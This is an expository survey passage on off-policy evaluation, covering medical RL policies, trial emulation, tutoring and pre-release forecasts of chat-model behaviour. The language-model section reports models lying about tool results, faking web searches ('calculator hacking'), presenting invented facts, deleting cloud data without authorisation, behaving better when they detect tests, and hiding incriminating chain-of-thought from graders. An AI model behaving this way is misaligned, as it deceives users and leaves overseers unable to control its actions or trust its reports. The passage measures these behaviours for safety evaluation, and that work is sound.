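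Some experiments have instead measured how AI treatment advice affects doctors. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* used the AI Clinician's suggested doses in 24 patient scenarios. In October 2026, *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* compared the estimated value of another sepsis policy with that of doctors' decisions, overall and by case complexity. Its experiment tested whether the advice led critical-care doctors to choose treatments that experts had rated highly, but did not measure patient outcomes.

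## Treatment policies later tried on people

Untested estimates are common across intensive care, not just in sepsis. *Does Reinforcement Learning Improve Outcomes for Critically Ill Patients?*, a review by Otten, Jagesar and colleagues, covers 36 papers found in a search up to March 2022. All of them reported that a learned policy outperformed clinicians on past records, and none showed that it improved outcomes for patients. The estimates may all be favorable partly because researchers don't publish disappointing ones. But an evaluation method that almost never rates a policy below clinicians is little help in deciding which policies to try.

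Insulin dosing is easier to test because doctors adjust doses daily, a finger-prick test shows the effect within hours, and a slightly wrong dose is usually correctable.

### An insulin policy tried on 16 patients

*Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes RL-DITR, a system that recommends insulin doses for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. The researchers trained it on the records of 12,981 patients in Shanghai. A world model predicts how a patient's blood glucose will respond to each dose. The policy learns partly by trial and error inside that model and partly by copying what doctors prescribed. Each glucose reading earns a reward between −1 and 1, with −1 for any reading below 3.9 mmol/L, which is dangerously low.

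In offline evaluation, a self-normalised importance-weighted estimate favoured RL-DITR over the other methods the team tried. RL-DITR's doses differed from the doctors' by 1.10 units on average, but this measures how closely it imitated them, not whether patients would do better. The team also found that patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones had the best glucose control. This is weak support, because Gottesman and colleagues found the same pattern in sepsis with a policy that chose doses at random.

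Wang and colleagues then tested the system in four stages.

| Stage | Patients | What the team compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past cases, development hospital | 40 | Doses with those of an expert panel | Average error 1.18 units, against 1.46 for junior doctors and 0.95 for senior ones |
| Past cases, another hospital | 45 | The system's plans with the treating doctors', judged blind | Panel preferred the system's plan 64% of the time, and 66% when it repeated the review |
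| Current patients | 20 | Endocrinologists' opinions of 40 plans at the bedside | Doctors adopted 77.5% at the second review |
| Trial | 16 | Average glucose on the first and last days of treatment | Fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L |

Only the last stage measured what happened to patients treated on the system's advice. The trial lasted up to five days per patient, and a doctor could reject any recommendation. The share of time that patients' glucose was between 3.9 and 10.0 mmol/L rose from 61% to 86%, and no patient had an episode of severe low blood sugar.

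The trial had no control group, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from RL-DITR. The patients had been admitted to hospital for poorly controlled glucose, ate standard meals there, and would have received insulin anyway. When the team calculated how many patients to recruit, they assumed that average glucose would start at 11 mmol/L and fall by 2.5 when doctors adjusted the insulin, which is the same fall they later saw with RL-DITR.

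The offline estimate also can't be compared directly with the trial result, because the estimate was of the total reward the policy would earn and the trial measured a change in average glucose. A patient who stays at 8 mmol/L can have the same average as one who swings between 3.5 and 12.5, but the policy earns −1 for each of the second patient's low readings. The team could have compared the two directly by calculating the same reward from the trial's glucose readings and from those of a randomised group treated by doctors alone.

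Even then, the trial would have tested the policy as edited by doctors, who accepted 90.2% of its recommendations. Off-policy evaluation normally estimates the results of following the policy at every decision. If each acceptance were independent, only about 36% of patients would have had ten recommendations in a row followed.

### What a control group changed

A related system from the same hospital has been tested in a randomised trial. It began with *Real-time artificial intelligence assisted insulin dosage titration system for glucose control* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which trained a model to predict insulin doses from the records of 3,275 patients. In the paper's own trial, which had 23 patients and no control group, average glucose fell from 11.3 to 7.9 mmol/L in about a week.

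Ying, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control*, then randomly assigned 149 patients at three hospitals to the system or to senior endocrinologists. Over five days, glucose was in the target range 76.4% of the time with the system and 73.6% with the doctors. The estimated difference was 2.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 8.0). The trial allowed a shortfall of up to 6 points for the system to count as no worse than the doctors. The system met that standard, but the trial did not show that it was better.

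Average glucose was only about 0.25 mmol/L lower with the system than with the doctors, and that difference could easily be due to chance. In the uncontrolled trial, average glucose fell by 3.4 mmol/L over a week. A change over time isn't directly comparable with a difference between groups, but the two figures suggest that most of the earlier improvement would have happened under a good doctor's care too.

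This trial doesn't test an off-policy estimate either. Chen and colleagues had measured how closely their model predicted doses, with a typical error of 1.30 units on test data, but had not estimated how much better patients would do. Their system learned to prescribe like experienced doctors and, as expected, got similar results. RL-DITR is meant to improve on the prescriptions it learned from, which is harder to confirm.

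### Other policies with an estimate

The closest match between an estimate and a prospective outcome comes from a study of sprinters. *Adaptive training load optimization for sprinters via offline reinforcement learning* reports three off-policy estimates of a training policy's average reward, between 0.39 and 0.42, compared with 0.27 for the logged training. Sprinters whose training followed the policy earned higher rewards than a control group, calculated with the same formula, so the estimates were right about the direction of the difference.

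But the researchers didn't calculate uncertainty for the estimates, and they call the comparison of rewards descriptive. The policy had learned to raise this reward, so a higher score doesn't establish that the training made anyone faster. It is little reassurance that the three estimates are close, because estimators that use the same log can share its biases.

*Statistical Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026) cites several recent trials of digital health programmes that used reinforcement learning. Policies in such programmes often keep learning from participants during the trial, so there is no fixed policy whose value an earlier estimate could have predicted. The survey gives good reasons for this continued learning. The people in a new deployment may differ from those in the old data, and the technology and its effects can change within a few years.

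Most medical policies have still been tested only on patient records. *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery* reports an insulin policy that had not yet treated anyone. Its estimated reward was 1.29 higher than the clinicians' in internal testing but only 0.39 higher in an external group of 649 patients, a drop of more than two-thirds.

In *Reinforcement learning evaluation of treatment policies for patients with hepatitis C virus*, Oselio, Singal and colleagues (2022) used the records of 3,792 US veterans to compare four rules for deciding whom to treat. The rule with the lowest estimated risk of cirrhosis prioritised patients by a published risk score. The study also used that score as the outcome, in place of actual cases of cirrhosis, which gave the rule a built-in advantage. A trial that counted cases of cirrhosis could therefore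 contradict the estimate even if the importance weighting had worked perfectly.

The practice had changed little by late 2026. In August, Li, Liu and Kang (2026) reported in *Preventing relapse in ulcerative colitis remission maintenance* an estimated average reward of 0.552 for a policy that adjusts herbal treatment, compared with 0.063 for clinicians. They used a learned reward model and called for a prospective evaluation before routine use. No published trial in patients appears to have checked an off-policy estimate against the same reward measured prospectively in a randomised comparison.

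### Tutoring software

Education offers a closer comparison because a tutoring program can try a new policy on a class at little risk and repeat the trial the next term. The policy chooses the next problem or decides whether to show a worked solution, and the reward is usually a test score at the end.

In *Robust Evaluation Matrix* (2017), Doroudi, Aleven and Brunskill describe a new policy for a program that teaches fractions. They designed it using a model of student learning fitted to data from earlier students. Simulations with that model predicted that the new policy would lead to clearly better test scores than a standard policy. With real students, test scores under the two policies did not differ significantly.

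A policy designed inside a student model can exploit that model's errors, just as a robot policy can when trained inside a world model. To guard against this, the researchers simulate every policy under several student models that make different assumptions. Suppose the new policy scores 80% and the old one 70% in the model used to design the new policy, but the scores are 69% and 70% in another model that fits the data equally well. The predicted gain then depends on which model is right, and it may not appear in a classroom experiment. If the new policy scores higher under every model, the case for trying it is stronger, though all the models could still share a mistake.

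Gao, Chi and colleagues have worked on the estimator instead. In teaching, a single test score arrives after a long series of decisions, and much of what a student knows is hidden. Their method, HOPE (human-centric off-policy evaluation), addresses this by spreading the final score back over the individual decisions before estimating each policy's value. On policies that university students had used, it predicted the results better than existing estimators did. That is useful evidence that such estimates can work with people, but teaching software is an easier and safer setting than intensive care, since the program records its own decisions and a poor choice of exercise does little harm.

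### Drug trials reproduced from insurance records

The largest tests of observational estimates in medicine concern single treatments. In a target trial emulation, researchers write down the rules of a randomised trial and imitate the trial with existing records. They find patients who would have qualified, compare those who started one drug with those who started the other, adjust for recorded differences such as age and previous illness, and count the same outcomes over the same period.

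RCT-DUPLICATE, whose main results appeared in 2023, did this for 32 trials using three US insurance databases. According to *Design Differences Explain Variation in Results*, the project chose trials that mattered to drug regulators and whose patients, treatments and outcomes could be identified from insurance claims. The trials included both large and small effects, which raises the correlation.

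The linear correlation between the emulated and actual results was 0.82. For the 16 trials that the researchers could imitate closely it was 0.93, though they made this division after seeing the results. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials*, describe a later analysis of 29 of the 32, which traced much of the disagreement to three features of the trials:

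- Treatment began in hospital, where insurance claims don't record individual drugs.
- Patients had to stop some of their existing medicines when they joined, which rarely happens in ordinary care.
- The drug took a long time to work, and patients in ordinary care often stop sooner than trial participants do.

Their own review covers 106 pairs of emulations and trials from 49 studies, including most of RCT-DUPLICATE's. The correlation between emulated and trial effects was 0.58 across all pairs and 0.83 across the 62 in which the emulation closely imitated the trial. On average, the emulations did not overestimate or underestimate the effects by much, but the emulated effect was within 20% of the trial's in only 59% of pairs.

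The review also counts a pair as agreeing if the difference between the two results is small relative to their combined uncertainty:

$$\frac{|\hat\theta_{\text{records}} - \hat\theta_{\text{trial}}|}{\sqrt{s_{\text{records}}^2 + s_{\text{trial}}^2}} < 1.96,$$

where each $\hat\theta$ is the logarithm of an estimated effect and each $s$ its standard error. By this test 79% of pairs agreed, and 87% of the close ones. If both methods were unbiased and measured the same effect, about 95% would.

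This is a lenient standard when the results are imprecise. Suppose a trial finds that a drug cuts the rate of heart attacks by 20%, the emulation finds no effect, and both logarithms have a standard error of 0.1. The ratio is 1.58, so the pair counts as agreeing, although a doctor would draw different conclusions from the two results. Only half of the pairs in the review matched on whether there was a statistically significant effect and in which direction.

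Small choices in how a study emulates a trial can greatly affect its result. Two emulations of one trial used veterans' records in which 98.8% of patients were men, compared with 66% in the trial, and neither agreed with the trial's result. How a study handles timing can reverse its result. A Swedish study that carefully emulated IDEAL, a trial of when to start dialysis, found almost no difference in mortality, as the trial had. Conventional analyses of the same question went wrong because patients who start dialysis late must have survived until then.

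### Hindsight again

All the emulations in the 2026 review were done after their trials had reported results, so they are backtests and may have benefited from hindsight. Only 35% of the studies had a public protocol or registration, and the review could not rule out that failed emulations went unpublished.

An earlier analysis by Hemkens and colleagues, which the review cites, compared studies of routine health records with later trials of the same treatments. Across 16 comparisons, the estimated effects on mortality were about 31% more favourable in the records studies than in the trials. If a drug reduced the odds of death by 10% in a trial, the earlier records study would typically have shown a reduction of about 31%.

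Hindsight may explain only part of the contrast. Most of those earlier studies did not set out to imitate a trial, so they were more prone to design errors like the one in the dialysis example. To separate the effects of hindsight from those of design errors, researchers would have to register careful emulations before the trial results are released.

A small average error also does not make any one study trustworthy. *Comparative effectiveness and safety of pharmaceuticals assessed in observational studies* combined 29 reviews that compared observational drug studies with trials. The median ratio between the observational and trial results was 0.92, close to the ideal of 1, but 43% of the differences were extreme by the paper's definition.

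### Why a learned policy is harder to evaluate

RCT-DUPLICATE's correlation of 0.93 shouldn't be assumed to hold for policies like the AI Clinician. A typical drug comparison involves one decision between two common options, so there are plenty of records for each. A patient's record can be used to evaluate a sequential policy only if the doctors' choices matched the policy's throughout the stay, and fewer than 1% of patients in Gottesman and colleagues' sepsis data met that condition.

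Repeated decisions are also harder to evaluate than a single one because each treatment can change the measurements that guide the next. Yesterday's insulin dose affects this morning's glucose, which affects today's dose. An analyst who ignores the morning reading will find that high doses go with high glucose and may conclude that insulin is harmful. But an ordinary regression that holds the reading constant leaves out the part of the benefit of yesterday's dose that came from lowering that reading. Sequential weighting and FQE can handle this if the record contains everything that influenced the doctors. However, hidden confounding can enter at every decision instead of just one.

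The question is also less well defined for a learned policy than for an emulated trial. An emulation starts with a protocol that specifies who takes part, what they receive and which outcome counts, and it compares two treatments that someone else chose. A learned policy comes from a search through the records, and it may recommend sequences of treatment that no doctor has given, for which there is no trial to imitate.

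Unlike insurance claims, intensive-care records show hour by hour which drugs a patient received in hospital. This removes one of the three causes of disagreement in RCT-DUPLICATE, but not the shortage of matching patients or hidden confounding.

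## Language models: replaying logged conversations before release

A developer about to release a chat model wants to know how often it will misbehave with real users, for example by claiming to have finished work it never did. The logs contain only the previous model's replies, and importance weighting can't turn those into an estimate for the new model. The weight for a reply is the product of one probability ratio for each word, often hundreds in all. If the new model were 5% less likely than the old one to choose each word of a 300-word reply, the weight would be $0.95^{300}$, or about 0.0000002.

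A chat model, unlike a treatment policy, can act on old records without endangering anyone. The developer can give it a logged conversation, have it write the next reply and check whether that reply is acceptable. OpenAI published an early version of this method in December 2025. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, compared the method's forecasts with how models behaved after release.

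### From an old conversation to a forecast

1. The researchers draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. They keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, which the researchers add to their list.
4. Another language model, the grader, labels each reply for every kind of misbehaviour on the list. The share of replies with a given label is the forecast.
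5. After release, the same grader labels real replies from the new model.

If $g$ is 1 for a bad reply and 0 otherwise, the forecast is

$$\hat r = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n g(x_i, a_i), \qquad a_i \sim \pi(\cdot|x_i),$$

where the conversations $x_i$ come from the old model's log and the replies $a_i$ from the new model. This is close to the direct method, with the grader in place of a learned reward model. The new model's actions are sampled afresh and the grader reads each one, so it doesn't have to guess the reward from what happened after different replies.

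A grader can still be wrong, and the check after release won't reveal the error. If the grader misses half of all lies both before and after release, a forecast of 100 lies per 100,000 replies can match the observed rate even though the true rate is 200.

### Twenty kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 with four successive reasoning models: GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They excluded business accounts, OpenAI staff and conversations with attachments. They tracked 20 behaviours, of which 11 involved disallowed or harmful content and nine involved misaligned behaviour, such as deceiving the user.

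The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were backtests. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered forecasts before OpenAI released the model in March 2026. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts in April, after the release but before looking at the outcomes, so they could not have tuned the new forecasts to the results. The table shows eight of the 20 behaviours, as rates per 100,000 replies.

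| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Presenting invented facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
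| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives the median error across all the forecasts as a factor of 1.5. For a behaviour that occurs in 10 of every 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 7 per 100,000. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses the web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. That forecast was too low by a factor of 21.

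Across the 60 combinations of behaviour and model, forecast and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This partly reflects the fact that some behaviours are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the forecasts and 0.87 for a baseline that assumes no change from GPT-5.2's rates. The median error was also about the same for both, a factor of 1.5.

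In their registered test, Williams and colleagues compared the replay forecasts with the no-change assumption, scoring each by how probable it had made the observed count. The replay forecasts did better on 11 of the 20 behaviours but had a slightly worse average score ($p = 0.66$). Common behaviours dominate this score. Without the poor forecast for invented facts, the replay forecasts would have had the better average.

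Replaying did better on behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, beating the no-change assumption on 8 of 11. Developers most need to know about these changes, but nobody can identify them before release, and selecting them afterwards guarantees that the no-change assumption looks bad.

### Comparison with purpose-built tests

OpenAI also tests each model on difficult prompts taken from past conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. These tests overestimate how often models misbehave in deployment. GPT-5.1 gave an unsafe reply to 15.9% of the prompts about hate, but the grader found hateful content in only 0.038% of its replies to real users.

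The tests could still show whether a new model is better or worse than the last one. Williams and colleagues checked this on 13 cases in which the real rate of a type of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Replaying logged conversations predicted the direction of the change in 12 cases, and testing on difficult prompts predicted it in seven. Three of the six cases that the difficult prompts missed concerned extremism, where neither model gave an unsafe reply in the test, so it predicted no change.

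The researchers converted the test results into rates by fitting a line for each behaviour to the results of three earlier models. GPT-5.4 gave no unsafe replies to the prompts about non-violent wrongdoing, so the line predicted 0.7 cases per 100,000 real replies. The observed rate was 11.4, and the replay forecast was 12.0. Replaying was more accurate than the test-based method on six of the nine behaviours that both covered ($p = 0.047$). But the researchers corrected an error in the comparison after seeing the outcomes, and they don't treat this result as confirmatory.

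Replayed conversations are also harder for a model to recognise as tests, which matters because a model may behave better when it detects a test. When asked to tell tests from real use, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests. The figure was at least 98.9% for a range of standard tests, including coding and mathematics benchmarks.

### What users write next

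The replayed conversations contain the old model's replies and users' reactions to them, but a new model may lead people to write different things. Suppose the new model gives harmful answers to 10% of messages that repeat a refused request, and to no other messages. If such repeats make up 1 in 1,000 messages under the old model, the forecast is 10 harmful answers per 100,000 replies. If the new model refuses more often and repeats rise to 3 in 1,000, the real rate will be 30 per 100,000.

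To measure the effect of such changes, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 reply both to GPT-5.2's logged conversations and to its own. The rates in the two sets of replies differed by a factor of about 2.5 at most. The larger errors came from the simulation. When GPT-5.4 replied again to its own users' conversations, the rates did not always match those in its real replies. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated the replayed replies with different software from the live service.

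So in this test, changes in users' messages mattered less than faults that engineers may be able to fix. But the models tested were successive versions of one product, and a model with new abilities could attract quite different requests. The method also replays only one reply at a time, though in preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates.

Older conversations give some idea of how well replay predicts behaviour when usage has changed more. WildChat is a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 with two earlier OpenAI models. Estimates from replaying 100,000 of them were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private logs. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports that the replays reproduced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at close to the real rate,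 although the conversations were much older than the behaviour. But errors for the six behaviours most closely tied to tools and long tasks were about 37 times as large as those for the rest.

### Tasks that use tools

A coding agent may run hundreds of commands in one task, and each result affects what it does next. The old log doesn't contain the results of commands that only the new model would run. Letting the unreleased model run them on live systems could cause the damage that the forecast is meant to prevent.

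Williams and colleagues instead had another language model simulate the results. This simulator could consult the original task record, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past commands and their results, and read-only versions of online services. They tested it on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. They then showed a third model a real and a simulated continuation and asked it to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% of the time when the simulator had all of them. Random guessing would give 50%.

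The researchers had repeatedly adjusted the simulator to fool this judge, so the 49.5% result may overstate how realistic the simulator is. The original record is also less useful the further the new model departs from what the old one did. A more relevant check replays GPT-5.4's tasks with GPT-5.4 and compares the resulting rates of misbehaviour with the real ones. OpenAI describes the differences as just about within the margin of error.

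### Forecasts for later models

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the model, compares two simulations with each other, not with real use. GPT-5.5 and the new GPT-5.6 Sol both replied to conversations from GPT-5.5's log, so errors common to both simulations should largely cancel, as they do in uplift estimates. The comparison predicted that disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies.

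OpenAI checked the simulation by using GPT-5.5 to replay its own conversations. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. This check excludes errors caused by changes in what users write. Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI had also used it to replay GPT-5.4's conversations, but later changes to the simulation prevented a fair comparison of those forecasts with the outcomes.

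OpenAI predicted that, in internal coding work, GPT-5.6 Sol would more often take serious unauthorised actions, such as deleting cloud data without asking. Monitoring of real internal use showed increases similar in size to those predicted. This is encouraging, but the forecast was easier because some of the replayed tasks came from an earlier version of Sol.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. It also reports that Astra is less likely to reveal incriminating information in its chain of thought, the written reasoning before an answer, which OpenAI's graders have relied on to detect misaligned behaviour. If a grader caught 80% of one model's misbehaviour and 40% of another's, the second would get half as many flags even if both misbehaved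 equally often. Some of Astra's apparent improvement could therefore come from graders missing more of its misbehaviour.

### Estimating an agent's success from logs

*Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) compares six estimators that use only one agent's logs to predict how often a different agent completes its tasks. The comparison covers four sets of tasks, including HotpotQA, in which an agent answers questions by combining facts from several documents, and ALFWorld, in which it does household chores in a simulated home described in text.

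Their own estimator, ADWM, runs the agent inside a learned world model, as in the robot studies. This world model generates a numerical representation of what the agent would see next instead of video, and another component predicts the reward. The table shows each estimator's rank correlation with real performance. The ALFWorld columns are for two versions of one agent, and the average covers all six comparisons in the study.

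| Estimator | HotpotQA, 5 policies | HotpotQA, 10 policies | ALFWorld, version 1 | ALFWorld, version 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADWM | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Self-normalised weighting | 0.90 | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.48 |
| FQE | −0.10 | 0.12 | 0.82 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| Direct method | 0.00 | −0.45 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.07 |
| Doubly robust | −0.90 | −0.64 | 0.21 | 0.40 | −0.15 |
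| Importance weighting | −0.90 | −0.52 | −0.82 | −0.70 | −0.61 |

Importance weighting failed, as expected with weights that ranged over 16 to 30 orders of magnitude. Liu and colleagues attribute the high scores for self-normalised weighting to ties created by rounding tiny numbers to zero. The simple direct method scored zero in most columns because their version did not account for which actions the new agent would take, so it gave every policy the same estimate.

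ADWM's results are promising but rest on few policies. Most of the comparisons are between a single agent and versions of itself that act at random 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the time. Anyone told those percentages could probably guess most of the ranking. With five policies, a random ordering would reach a correlation of at least 0.90 about one time in 24. The study barely tests the harder problem a developer faces when choosing between two competent agents.

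ADWM also steers its predictions towards observations that make the agent's later actions more likely. In a real environment, what the agent sees next depends only on what has already happened, so this steering can distort the estimated success rate. But it seemed to help with ranking, since removing the steering in a single run on a simulated shopping site cut the correlation from 0.90 to 0.30.

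### Extrapolating to very rare behaviour

Replaying logged conversations can't measure behaviour that almost never occurs. OpenAI puts the lowest rate it could measure in its experiments at about 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a million replays.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from each query by measuring the probability that the model will respond to it in the unwanted way. That probability can be one in a million for a query that looks safe in every ordinary test. As the number of queries $n$ grows, the most dangerous one found tends to become more dangerous. The researchers found that its probability $Q(n)$ roughly follows

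$$-\log Q(n) = C\,n^{-k},$$

where $C$ and $k$ are positive constants that they estimate from the ten most dangerous queries in a small test.

Suppose the highest probability is about one in a million among 100 queries and one in 10,000 among 1,000 queries. Its base-10 logarithm rises from −6 to −4, so each tenfold increase in queries multiplies the logarithm by two-thirds. The next two values are −2.67 and −1.78, so the formula predicts a highest probability of about 0.2% among 10,000 queries and 1.7% among 100,000.

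Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude models from 2024, using machine-written requests for instructions to make dangerous substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, rising to 86% when they used 900 queries to predict 90,000. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some misses were very large. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the queries instead of the ten most dangerous.

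Queries that are each unlikely to produce a harmful answer can together pose a serious risk. If each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, there is a 63% chance of at least one. When Jones and colleagues used 1,000 queries to forecast this combined risk, their forecasts were off by a factor of about 20 on average.

These tests compared small samples with large ones from the same source, and did not compare a forecast with a real release. They also don't account for users who change their requests after seeing how a model responds. Williams and colleagues suggest that future work could replay risky conversations more often than they occur, then correct the result for the skewed sample. This would use importance weights again, but for the choice of conversation instead of every word in the reply. It still couldn't reveal a failure that only a new kind of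 request would trigger.

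## How the error grows with distribution shift

Estimates became less reliable as the target policy moved away from the logging policy at Criteo, in the sepsis records and in many of the other comparisons. A short formula gives the size of this loss of reliability for importance weighting. Theory gives only upper bounds on the error of direct methods, and these depend on assumptions that are hard to confirm from a log.

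### One decision

Take a single situation, and let $w = \pi(a)/\mu(a)$ be the importance weight of a logged action. If the log has support for the target policy, the weights average 1, because the logging probabilities cancel and the target policy's probabilities add up to 1. Their mean square is

$$\mathbb{E}_\mu[w^2] = \sum_a \frac{\pi(a)^2}{\mu(a)} = 1 + \sum_a \frac{(\pi(a)-\mu(a))^2}{\mu(a)} = 1 + \chi^2.$$

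The last sum is the chi-square divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. It is zero when the policies are identical. When there are many situations, the same formula holds after averaging over them.

In the formula for the effective sample size, $(\sum w_i)^2/\sum w_i^2$, the sum of the weights is close to $n$ in a large log and the sum of their squares is close to $n(1+\chi^2)$, so

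$$n_{\mathrm{eff}} \approx \frac{n}{1+\chi^2}.$$

In the first worked example, the logging policy showed item B 10% of the time and the target policy always showed it. The mean squared weight is $1/0.1 = 10$, so 1,000 records have an effective sample size of $1{,}000/10 = 100$, the same figure we got by adding up the weights.

Metelli, Faccio and colleagues (2018), in *Policy Optimization via Importance Sampling*, prove that the variance of the importance-weighted estimate is at most $R^2(1+\chi^2)/n$, where $R$ is the largest possible reward. Agapiou, Papaspiliopoulos and colleagues (2015), in *Importance Sampling*, also use the mean squared weight, $1+\chi^2$, as the main measure of how many records the method needs. Their bound covers the worst case over all rewards of limited size, so a particular estimate can be much more accurate than the bound implies. For instance, if every action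 earns the same reward, the self-normalised estimate is exact however uneven the weights are. *A First Course in Monte Carlo Methods* (2024) warns that the effective sample size can't fully describe the accuracy of any one estimate.

### Ten decisions, or fifty

The probability of a whole episode is the product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's own probabilities of moving from one situation to the next. The environment's part is the same under both policies, so it cancels in the ratio. The weight of an episode with $H$ steps is therefore $W = w_1 w_2 \cdots w_H$. If each step has the same mean squared weight in every situation, these multiply too:

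$$\mathbb{E}_\mu[W^2] = (1+\chi^2)^H.$$

Suppose the logging policy chooses between two actions with equal probability, and the target policy picks the first with probability $p$. The mean squared weight per step is $1+(2p-1)^2$. The table shows how it grows, and the effective sample size of a log of 10,000 episodes.

| Target policy's probability for the first action | Factor per step | Factor over 10 steps | Factor over 50 steps | Effective episodes, 10 steps | Effective episodes, 50 steps |
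|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.04 | 1.5 | 7.1 | 6,756 | 1,407 |
| 75% | 1.25 | 9.3 | 70,000 | 1,074 | 0.14 |
| 90% | 1.64 | 141 | 5.5 × 10¹⁰ | 71 | 0.0000002 |

A target policy that only slightly prefers one action is still easy to evaluate over 50 steps. If it chooses that action 90% of the time, evaluation is difficult over ten steps and infeasible over 50.

In the ten-step log, about ten of the 10,000 episodes contain the first action at every step. Each of these has a weight of 357, and together they supply about 35% of the total weight. Another 98 or so contain it nine times and supply 39%, so roughly 1% of the log determines most of the estimate.

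With 50 steps, the target policy would typically take the first action about 45 times. Only one logged episode in 475 million has at least that many. A log of 10,000 episodes will almost certainly have none, and if rewards are never negative, the plain importance-weighted estimate will nearly always be far too low. It is still unbiased because, very rarely, a log would contain such an episode and give an enormous estimate.

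The effective sample size calculated from that log would understate the problem. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) notes that the calculated figure can never fall below 1, but the theoretical figure here is far smaller. The average weight is again a clearer warning.

For language models, researchers often measure the distance between two models by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average logarithm of the ratio of the new model's probability to the old model's, taken over text the new model writes. *Context-aware surrogate modeling for balancing approximation and sampling costs* (2020) gives the inequality $1+\chi^2 \ge e^{\mathrm{KL}}$. KL divergence adds up over words, so an average of 0.1 per word gives 30 for a 300-word reply. The log would then need at least $e^{30}$, or about ten trillion, replies for each effective one.

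An analyst can lose less precision by weighting each reward only for the actions up to and including the one that produced it. In the 90% example, the first reward has a factor of 1.64, and only the tenth has the full factor of 141. The self-normalised version of this method was usually the best weighting method in the experiments by Voloshin and colleagues, but it came within 10% of the most accurate method of any kind in only 4.7% of conditions.

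### Weighting situations instead of histories

The growth comes from weighting entire histories, even when most of the history no longer matters. Suppose that in the 90% example the first of the two actions always leads to situation 1 and the other always leads to situation 2. At step 50, the target policy is in situation 1 in 90% of episodes, and the logging policy is there in 50%. How an episode reached that situation doesn't affect what happens next.

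There are only four combinations of situation and action. The target policy produces them 81%, 9%, 9% and 1% of the time, and each makes up 25% of the log. Weighting by the ratio of these frequencies gives a mean squared weight of

$$\frac{0.81^2 + 0.09^2 + 0.09^2 + 0.01^2}{0.25} \approx 2.69.$$

That figure is the same at steps 2 and 50, so 10,000 episodes are worth about 3,700 at either step, regardless of episode length.

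The two kinds of weight are closely related. If $d_t(x)$ is the share of episodes in situation $x$ at step $t$, then

$$\frac{d_t^\pi(x)}{d_t^\mu(x)} = \mathbb{E}_\mu\big[w_1 w_2 \cdots w_{t-1} \,\big|\, x_t = x\big].$$

The weight of a situation is the average weight of all the histories that lead to it. Calculating that average directly from the log would bring back the noise. Instead, an analyst can work forward one step at a time, or look for weights that make the target policy's visits to each situation match the flow from the situations before it.

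*Reward-Free Policy Space Compression for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a variance bound for such weights. It has the same form as the bound for a single decision, but uses the largest possible total reward instead of the largest single reward. Its divergence term compares the situations and actions that the two policies produce, so the bound contains no product over steps.

However, even when the propensities are known, the analyst has to estimate how often the target policy would visit each situation, and an error in that estimate biases the result. The record of each situation must also include everything in the past that affects the future. If a patient's reaction to an earlier drug matters but the record omits it, the method gives the same weight to patients who should have different weights.

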